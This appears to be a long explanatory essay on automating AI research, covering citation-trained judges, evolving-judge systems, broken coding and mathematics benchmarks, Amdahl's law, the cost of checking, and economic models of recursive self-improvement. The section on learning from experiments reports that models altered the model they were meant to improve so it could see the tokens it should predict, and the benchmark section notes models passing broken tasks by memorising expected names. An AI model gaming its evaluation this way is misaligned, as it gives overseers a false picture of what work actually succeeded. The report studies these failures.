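Citations can provide a training signal without a written rubric. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) showed a model the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period, and rewarded it for picking the one with far more citations. Using about 720,000 such pairs, they raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in the training pairs.

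Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes follow-up ideas. The judge compared every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models, deciding by majority vote, preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's for 81.5% of papers. When a judge without citation training supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. The improvement may partly reflect preferences that language models share, since no person compared the ideas or tested them in experiments.

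Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect prestige and visibility more than quality. Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their judge also improved on pairs matched for author and institution, but they acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. A judge that has learned to predict popularity might also push a model towards fashionable subjects.

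Developers also can't tell from the tournament's rewards whether the ideas are improving. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the ideas are useless or excellent.

### Learning from experiments

Experimental results should give a more reliable reward because attractive writing can't change them. When Si and colleagues used results as the reward on two small problems in AI training, the average idea improved but the best ideas didn't, and the model's ideas narrowed to a few simple changes.

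As training went on, the model also reasoned less before proposing ideas. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning produced more complicated ideas, which the coding model more often failed to implement. The reward therefore depended on the coding model's ability as well as the idea's quality.

Agents can also exploit flaws in an experiment's evaluation. Several times during early development, models altered the language model they were meant to improve so that it could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to rewrite the evaluation to prevent this.

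*Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies a similar loss of variety in agents that repeatedly edit and run code. The score comes from running the code, so researchers' common explanation for such losses, that models are learning from their own output, doesn't directly apply. Even a reliable verifier may not be enough to keep agents exploring.

Records of past work could provide feedback using fewer resources than new experiments. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) looks for points in agents' logs where an agent could have taken either of two directions, and uses the later work to estimate which was better. A model must then choose between them without seeing what happened next. This produces scored questions about decisions that no immediate test can settle, such as whether to write clean code or save time with a hasty version. But a good direction can look bad if the agent carried it out poorly.

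### Judges that improve with the agents

A fixed judge becomes less useful as agents learn its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judge improve as well. The title refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change would help. It also refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

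The system leaves the underlying language model unchanged and searches for better scaffold code, both for the agents and for their judges. It repeats four steps:

1. One judge stays fixed and scores the agents' work, so that the scores are comparable.
2. New judges compete on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as papers that reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. If a new judge does better than the current one, it takes over.
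4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old judge and has the new judge grade the old work again when needed.

An evolving code reviewer helped even on coding tasks, which already had tests. The best coding agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with a fixed evaluator.

Writing research papers had no test, so the search had to rely on its judges. Afterwards, four AI reviewers assessed the papers, and accepted these shares:

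| AI reviewer | Writer from the fixed-judge search | Best writer from the evolving-judge search |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from an earlier self-improving system | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-judge search | 64% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the evolving-judge search | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best writer took about five times as much computing as the fixed-judge search, but another writer, found with about as much computing as that search, still averaged a 38.8% acceptance rate. All four reviewers, including three that the new system hadn't produced, preferred the new writers. But individual reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers, so the average is weak evidence of how many were good, and no human reviewed any of them.

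The results for Olympiad mathematics were weaker. The new system's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, a difference well within the margin of error. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader their own system had produced, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

The reviewer from the fixed-judge search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this bias, Iacob and colleagues collected AI papers that an old judge had accepted and rewarded new judges for rejecting them. A judge that rejected every paper would earn that reward but would be only 50% accurate on the human-labelled papers, half of which were acceptances. The selected reviewer was about 80% accurate on those papers and accepted AI and human papers at similar rates.

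Equal acceptance rates aren't necessarily fair, because a good reviewer should have accepted far fewer of the AI papers if they were much worse, and no independent expert established how good they were. The reviewer may also have learned to recognise AI-written prose rather than bad research. The human-labelled examples keep its decisions fairly close to human ones, but they also pass on the inconsistency of those human decisions.

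### Errors in the measures themselves

Building a good measure is hard even when the task has a checkable answer. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified a standard test of programming, then stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

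OpenAI later audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers had used, which the instructions didn't give.

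If 30% of tasks rejected every correct solution that didn't rely on memory or luck, a perfect programmer would score 70%. A model that scored 80% would have to pass at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps by remembering or guessing the expected names. Training on such tasks would also reward this behaviour.

Mathematics benchmarks have similar flaws. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update released in June after human review addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set.

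In both cases, skilled teams made many mistakes when building benchmarks for tasks much easier to score than open-ended research, which weakens the claim that people can simply build the missing benchmark. The FrontierMath review is also encouraging, because AI helped find errors that the original vetting missed. AI systems may speed up both the research and the development of ways to score it.

### How much progress needs open-ended work?

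These difficulties matter less if most AI progress comes from work that can already be scored. Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic thinks that Claude excels at this work and that progress depends largely on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets results.

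Kapoor and Narayanan also expect rapid progress on tasks with clear scores, such as making existing systems more efficient, but not broad self-improvement. They point out that important bottlenecks can go unrecognised until they start to limit progress. For instance, the value of good reinforcement learning environments wasn't clear until developers began to use them.

Both sides therefore expect efficiency gains but disagree about what would follow. Cheaper training lets a laboratory run more experiments. Anthropic thinks this is most of what a laboratory needs, while Kapoor and Narayanan think someone still has to work out what those experiments should test.

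Neither side has measured how much progress each kind of work produces. Large ideas are rare, but one may account for more progress than hundreds of small improvements. Incremental work can also require judgement, for example about which failure to fix or whether a result on a small model will hold on a large one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say it is still unclear whether open-ended research is essential to self-improvement.

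AI companies could settle much of this with their own records. Suppose a new model scores ten points higher than the last one on tests that nobody used during development. The developer could retrain the model without each change in turn to see how much of the gain disappears, then check whether that change had a goal and a verifier before work on it began. Anthropic's view would look much stronger if changes with an existing verifier accounted for eight of the ten points, while Kapoor and Narayanan's would look much stronger if they accounted for two.

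The records would also have to include the work of creating each score. For example, counting Anthropic's project on weak supervisors as fully scored would leave out the work of the people who set it up. Removing changes one at a time can mislead too, because some changes help only in combination. It would also require retraining a frontier model repeatedly, which would be very expensive. Tests on smaller models would cost less but might not show which changes matter at full scale.

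Shadow evaluations could test more directly whether the lack of a verifier for open-ended research is only a temporary obstacle. Researchers could give agents unpublished questions before and after training them on rubrics, citations or experimental results, and have experts grade the agents' papers without knowing which were written after training. If the trained agents recovered better from failed ideas, that would be strong evidence that skills learned on scored tasks carry over to open-ended research.

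## How far speed can make up for weak judgement

The fourth step of the argument about automated research is that if training on scored tasks doesn't give agents better judgement, their speed won't make up for the weakness, because bad work wastes more time than speed saves. This could mean that research takes longer with agents than without them, or only that it gets faster by much less than the agents' raw speed suggests. The weaker claim follows from simple arithmetic in many cases, while the stronger one depends mainly on how long it takes to check the agents' work.

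### Three uses of speed

An agent can save time by finishing each step sooner, working alongside many copies of itself, or never stopping. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a future company with 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 50 times as fast as a person. They attribute a factor of 3 of that speedup to working around the clock.

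Open-ended research can easily use the extra hours. Suppose an experiment takes nine hours, and a researcher starts one every weekday morning and reads the result the next working day. An agent that read each result at once and started the next experiment could complete 18 a week instead of five.

A faster agent spends less time on reading, coding and analysis, but it still has to wait for experiments to run. If each experiment took nine hours and the thinking between experiments took one, an agent that thought 50 times as fast would cut each cycle from ten hours to just over nine.

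Extra copies are the hardest to use, because many steps depend on the result of an earlier one and copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore discount them heavily, treating a 50-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers as multiplying labour by only 50⁰·³, or about 3.2. The exponent is a guess, but some discount is clearly necessary.

### Amdahl's law

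In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. The same limit applies to any project in which only some of the work gets faster.

Suppose a project takes one year without AI. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − p) + p/s years, so the overall speed-up is:

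S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − p):

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI speeds up half of the work a hundredfold and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Using AI for more of the work would then help far more than making the AI even faster.

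Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired research taste. It describes direction-setting as a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If people kept only that part, the overall speedup would be limited to between about 11 times (if it is 9% of the work) and 100 times (if it is 1%). But time spent waiting for experiments also counts toward the slow part of the work, so the real limit could be much lower.

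The law also assumes that the faster work is as good as the work it replaces. Choosing a question may take 2% of a project's hours, but a bad choice can waste the other 98%. If agents finish projects 16.8 times as fast but each is only a quarter as likely to succeed, successes arrive 4.2 times as fast.

### The cost of checking

Suppose an agent works s times as fast as a person, but someone has to check each of its results, and checking takes a fraction c of the time a person would have needed to do the work. The overall speed-up is 1/(c + 1/s). If checking takes a fifth of the time, the speed-up can't exceed 5, and an agent that works 100 times as fast as a person achieves about 4.8.

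Failed results lower the gain further, because people have to check those too. If a share q of results passes, the speed-up becomes:

S = q / (c + 1/s)

With the same agent, S is 2.4 when half the results pass and 0.95 when a fifth do. Below about 21%, people would finish sooner by doing the work themselves, assuming their own attempts succeed. A laboratory could avoid losing this time by not using agents for such work, but only if it noticed the loss.

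Mistakes that pass the check add more human work. If one accepted result in ten contains an error that takes twice the original human work to undo, each accepted result requires, on average, an additional fifth of the original work. Even if every result passed and the agent were infinitely fast, the limit would drop from 5 to 2.5. The error rate may be higher than one in ten, as the earlier example of a reviewer with mostly false candidates showed.

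Extra copies of the agent don't raise these limits unless the laboratory also adds reviewers. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. An AI reviewer could help, but it might miss the same errors as the agent.

Automatic verifiers can nearly remove the limit on how far speed makes up for weak judgement. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), formal languages such as Lean greatly reduce the work of validating results. Without such a verifier, AI may mainly shift human effort from generating arguments to checking them, as it did in the successful collaboration described in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026). Researchers used language models to find a counterexample concerning AdaBoost, a well-known machine-learning algorithm. GPT-5.4 Pro took 12.5 hours to produce 21 responses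 on verification, and asking models to criticise the solution removed some but not all false claims of correctness.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, combines the effort of checking with Amdahl's law. He divides a task into decisions and calls one novel if the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to explain the novel decisions, check the output and correct the mistakes. He concludes that better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but that a task twice as long still needs twice the effort.

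In one of Liang's simulations, 80% of decisions are novel, and the agent gets 30% of those right. His settings imply that correcting errors takes more than half of all human effort. When 30% of decisions are novel, a much better agent reduces total effort by 57%. The simulations illustrate his assumptions but don't test them. Liang calls the proportional relationship "essentially bookkeeping". The relationship would not hold if an agent learned enough during a task to need fewer and fewer explanations.

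The human effort spent on checking grows in proportion to the length of a task, but making each step more reliable can also greatly reduce it. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Someone has to check the work every 22 steps to keep each stretch between checks at least 80% likely to succeed. If the probability rises to 0.999, one check every 223 steps is enough, which is about a tenth of the effort.

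### Labour and computing power

Agents give a laboratory more research labour, but experiments also need computing power. If computing power is fixed, the benefit of extra labour depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company uses about σ% more computing power per worker. If σ is above 1, labour and computing power replace each other fairly easily. If it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

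A standard formula gives research output F from computing power K and labour L. With equal weights, it is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and K and L both start at 1. If K stays at 1, the formula reduces to:

F = 1 / (½ + ½/L)

If labour and a second, fixed input have equal weight and their elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, output follows Amdahl's law with p = ½. A hundred times as much labour then raises output 1.98-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. If σ were 0.8, the ceiling would be 16 times the original output. At σ = 2 there would be no ceiling, and a hundred times as much labour would raise output about 30-fold. The argument about bottlenecks therefore depends heavily on σ, which is difficult to measure.

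Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how readily AI companies substitute computing power for employees. They studied how computing power per employee changed with the price of computing relative to wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power was 2.58, which means that they are good substitutes. The second was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

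The two estimates differ because they measure the second input differently. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their costs, as one would expect if computing power could replace labour. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments, which suggests labour couldn't replace them.

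It isn't clear which measure is right, because a new way to clean data may need only small experiments, whereas a new architecture may need a test near full scale. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, which amounts to assuming the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Their employee counts also include people who don't do research.

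Good judgement can partly replace computing power, because a researcher who designs better experiments or predicts large-scale results from small ones needs fewer large runs. Speed alone can't reduce the number of runs needed. In the earlier example, Ben could expect only two successes from 40 experiments, and if his computing budget covered only those 40, thinking faster wouldn't get him more successes. Weak judgement therefore does the most harm when experiments are scarce.

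### Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agents' abilities stay fixed. But if faster research produces better agents, those agents can speed up the next round of research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms.

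New ideas also get harder to find, so the loop doesn't automatically accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up without more human researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

- *The return to research.* Research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they set this at 1.
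- *The effect of efficiency on capabilities.* A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points.
- *The effect of capabilities on research.* This is the gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index, and it is the quantity they know least about.

The threshold is a rise in research productivity of about 15% per point. At that rate, 0.065 points would raise productivity by about 1%, enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

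Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. They start from a survey in which Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. They consider the fourfold figure too high, so the true return would be lower. On these numbers, a 1% improvement leads to only about another 0.6%, so the feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration.

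However, the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. They also expect the return per point to increase, so an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models contribute.

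Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, another of the paper's economists, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note that doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's view. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities are enough to drive the feedback loop. An acceleration could therefore begin in work that is easy to verify, such as coding and mathematics, even if AI remained weak at messier work. The lack of benchmarks would then limit what the acceleration produced, but would not stop it from starting.

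The acceleration could also be temporary. If training depends on two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips uses half of their capacity, better code can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with improvements that are easy to verify, such as running models more efficiently, than with new architectures. They call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

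### Full automation without a runaway loop

Feedback too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress considerably faster. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that full automation of AI research would speed up progress even without a runaway loop. The calculator estimates the size of this speed-up.

He identifies two causes. The first is that the supply of researchers would grow faster, because it would depend on computing power instead of hiring. More computing power means more copies, and training with more of it also makes each copy better. The second is feedback. If every improvement leads to r times as much further improvement, and r is less than 1, the total is:

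1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Feedback doubles the original gain when r = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when r = 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies r = 0.6, which would multiply the gain by 2.5. However, their estimate describes current AI assistance, while Davidson's formula applies after full automation.

Davidson's best guess is that software would improve 3.3 times as fast. He assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress and that computing power, the other half, keeps growing at a constant rate. Total progress would then be about 2.1 times as fast. That is far below the agents' own speed, but two years of progress would still happen in one.

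Greenblatt and Lifland reach a larger figure by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power:

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | None above today's median |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | Today's mixture |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

They think SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of NormalCorp's progress. If losing so much labour would slow progress that much, they argue, gaining a similar amount should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve algorithms about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

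The obvious objection is that the effects may not be symmetrical. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce far less, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, so it would be surprising if today's balance between computing power and labour were the point where extra labour stopped being useful. Their reply shifts the burden of proof, but it isn't based on a measurement of how much extra labour would help.

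A bigger problem with applying the AutomatedCorp estimate to agents with weak judgement is that the company's researchers are faster, more numerous and all as good as the best people. Davidson's calculator also assumes that AI can do the whole job. Neither estimate measures how much speed would achieve if agents still chose poor experiments.

### When the human share shrinks

Amdahl's law treats p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, as fixed, but laboratories can change the work they do. Suppose a scored project and an open-ended project each take a year without AI, and the scored one is worth 1 unit and the open-ended one 3. A laboratory would choose the open-ended project. Now suppose agents work 100 times as fast as people and can do 95% of the scored project but only half of the open-ended one. A year of scored projects is then worth 16.8 units, compared with 5.9 for open-ended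 ones. By switching to scored projects, the laboratory gets 5.6 times as much value as it did before AI, instead of about twice as much.

Liang applies Gustafson's law, which concerns doing more work in the same time instead of the same work faster. If a researcher still spends a fifth of each day making decisions, agents working 100 times as fast could produce 100 times as much in the rest of the day. This is valuable only if the extra work is worth doing without more human decisions.

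Agents may also run out of worthwhile scored work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model in which researchers pick apples from a tree and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Agents quickly strip the lower branches, and progress slows until they can reach higher or people pick the rest.

AI may also learn to do more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. In this model, the human-only share shrinks as AI improves but never quite reaches zero.

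Tadepalli objects to models that treat all research labour as interchangeable. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, extra work on one task can only partly make up for too little on another. For instance, a laboratory might run more experiments to compensate for thinking less about which ones to run.

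Even this limited substitution raises the ceiling a great deal. If AI can do a share α of tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where σ now describes how well tasks replace one another. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, σ would be 0 and the formula would give the limit from Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the results are:

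| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit under Amdahl's law | Tadepalli's model, AI labour worth 100 times the human workforce | Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 33 | 62 |
| 95% | 20 | 91 | About 2,200 |

For progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power, the share of work that only humans can do has to shrink fast enough and AI labour has to become cheap enough. Tadepalli scores each condition, with anything above 1 meaning it is met. He estimates 3.45 for the shrinking human share (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for cheaper AI labour (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. In 80% of them, the cost of AI labour is a tighter constraint than the work left to humans.

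Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which are measured on tasks that have scores, to estimate how fast the human share shrinks. The share may shrink more slowly than he estimates if people keep a task because nobody can verify the result, rather than because it takes too long. He also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so his ceilings are probably too high for research that depends on large training runs.

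Tadepalli's estimate is compatible with the one by Cunningham and colleagues because they answer different questions. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now.

### Where speed is enough

Speed can make up for weak judgement if failed attempts and reliable checks use few resources, and the agent has some chance of finding a good answer. Making training code run faster meets all these conditions. Searching for a formal proof is similar, although no number of attempts will help if the model can't come up with the necessary idea.

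Speed also helps when an expert chooses the question and agents do the engineering, provided the expert can check the results in much less time than the work would have taken. The gain then depends on how much of the expert's time the project still needs. An expert who can recognise a bad direction after an hour will get much more from fast agents than one who has to wait for a finished paper.

Speed is a poor substitute for good judgement when each experiment needs a large share of a laboratory's computing power, because a badly chosen experiment uses up resources that faster thinking can't replace. The same is true when telling a good result from a bad one requires slow expert review, because more results mean more to review.

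Speed also helps only if the agent uses the time it saves. Both agents in the shadow evaluations left more than half of their API budgets unspent, and the agents in *Into the Unknown* showed no clear benefit from working longer on a question. If an agent doesn't return to an earlier choice when its approach fails, working faster only gives it more unused time. A laboratory could instead start several agents on different approaches and have an expert stop the weak attempts early. This would use the agents' speed without relying on them to abandon a failing approach.

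## What AI developers' own records show

The leading AI companies already work roughly this way, with people choosing directions and agents doing much of the rest, so their records are a partial test of whether the agents' speed makes up for their weak judgement. Most published figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, rather than outcomes, such as how fast a company's models improve. Activity can grow many times over without changing outcomes much.

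### More code at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably conservative, because the tracing has gaps and because automatic tools, rather than people, generated some of the remaining lines.

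The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure measures quantity rather than quality. The company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have less reason to pad their code, but agents can produce long programs without that incentive.

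Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers have become, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his conclusion. His reasoning relies partly on Amdahl's law. If every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning, an engineer can produce eight times as much only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of the day. If coding took less time than that, the new code must need less planning per line than the old code. One reader suggested that this may be because developers now write code to test many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

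In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If the company would never have paid for four years of that work, counting it as four years of extra output exaggerates its value.

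Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Respondents may not have thought carefully about their own biases, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

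Staff estimates of their own productivity have kept rising. By the autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it has the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

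Anthropic measures success by having a Claude model judge sessions in which staff use Claude Code. A session counts as a success only if Claude Code clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

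That problem was open-ended in that nobody knew what caused the crashes, but everyone knew they had to stop. Research questions often lack such a clear end point. The judge may also count a session as a success when the user has overlooked a mistake, and the success rate can change when staff change what they ask for.

### Work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed alongside a list of more than sixty AI research and development tasks. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

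Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and Slack messages from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes. A Claude model might rate Claude's contribution too generously. The levels also have sharp boundaries, so if many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of all the work into AL4.

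The index doesn't show how much the 26% matters to progress. The decisions left to people, such as which experiment to run, may still determine whether a project succeeds.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, so the definition leaves out much of what makes research open-ended.

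Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure effort rather than output, since an agent stuck in a loop also adds to the total.

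Researchers' requests for help are more convincing evidence that the agents are useful. Posts to one of the main technical support channels fell, apparently without a rise elsewhere. Several teams that helped colleagues fix failing experiments had fewer visitors to their office hours, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had no reason to stay away unless they could solve their problems another way.

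OpenAI also used Epoch AI's taxonomy to classify the text that its agents produced. Every category of research work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. Planning may need far less text than coding, so this share may understate its importance. Still, the pattern fits OpenAI's statement that people choose the research direction.

The share of researchers' tasks that agents completed rose between January and July, but the agents often needed help. Over the last six months that OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These probably include much of the research that has no verifier, so the success rates may be weak evidence of how well agents do that research.

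In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam used the same data to estimate the length of tasks that agents could complete without human help 80% of the time. He estimated about 15 minutes for January to July, and July's results were close to the average. Without help, agents completed 86% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete coding tasks of about three hours with an 80% success rate.

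Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he considers the gap too large for that to be the whole explanation. The gap suggests that benchmark results overstate how long agents can work alone on real research. The flat trend is harder to interpret, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks that would still take a person 15 minutes, which could keep the success rate the same. A researcher may also step in because they have changed their mind or can see a quicker route, not because the agent has failed. The data do show that agents need frequent supervision, but even with it they can save a researcher a lot of time.

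### Is Anthropic making faster progress?

Anthropic's public estimates of AI's net effect have been much lower than its activity figures. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card (technical and safety report) published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

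The most thorough outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed in November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

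The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for growth in the scores since October 2025:

| METR's estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
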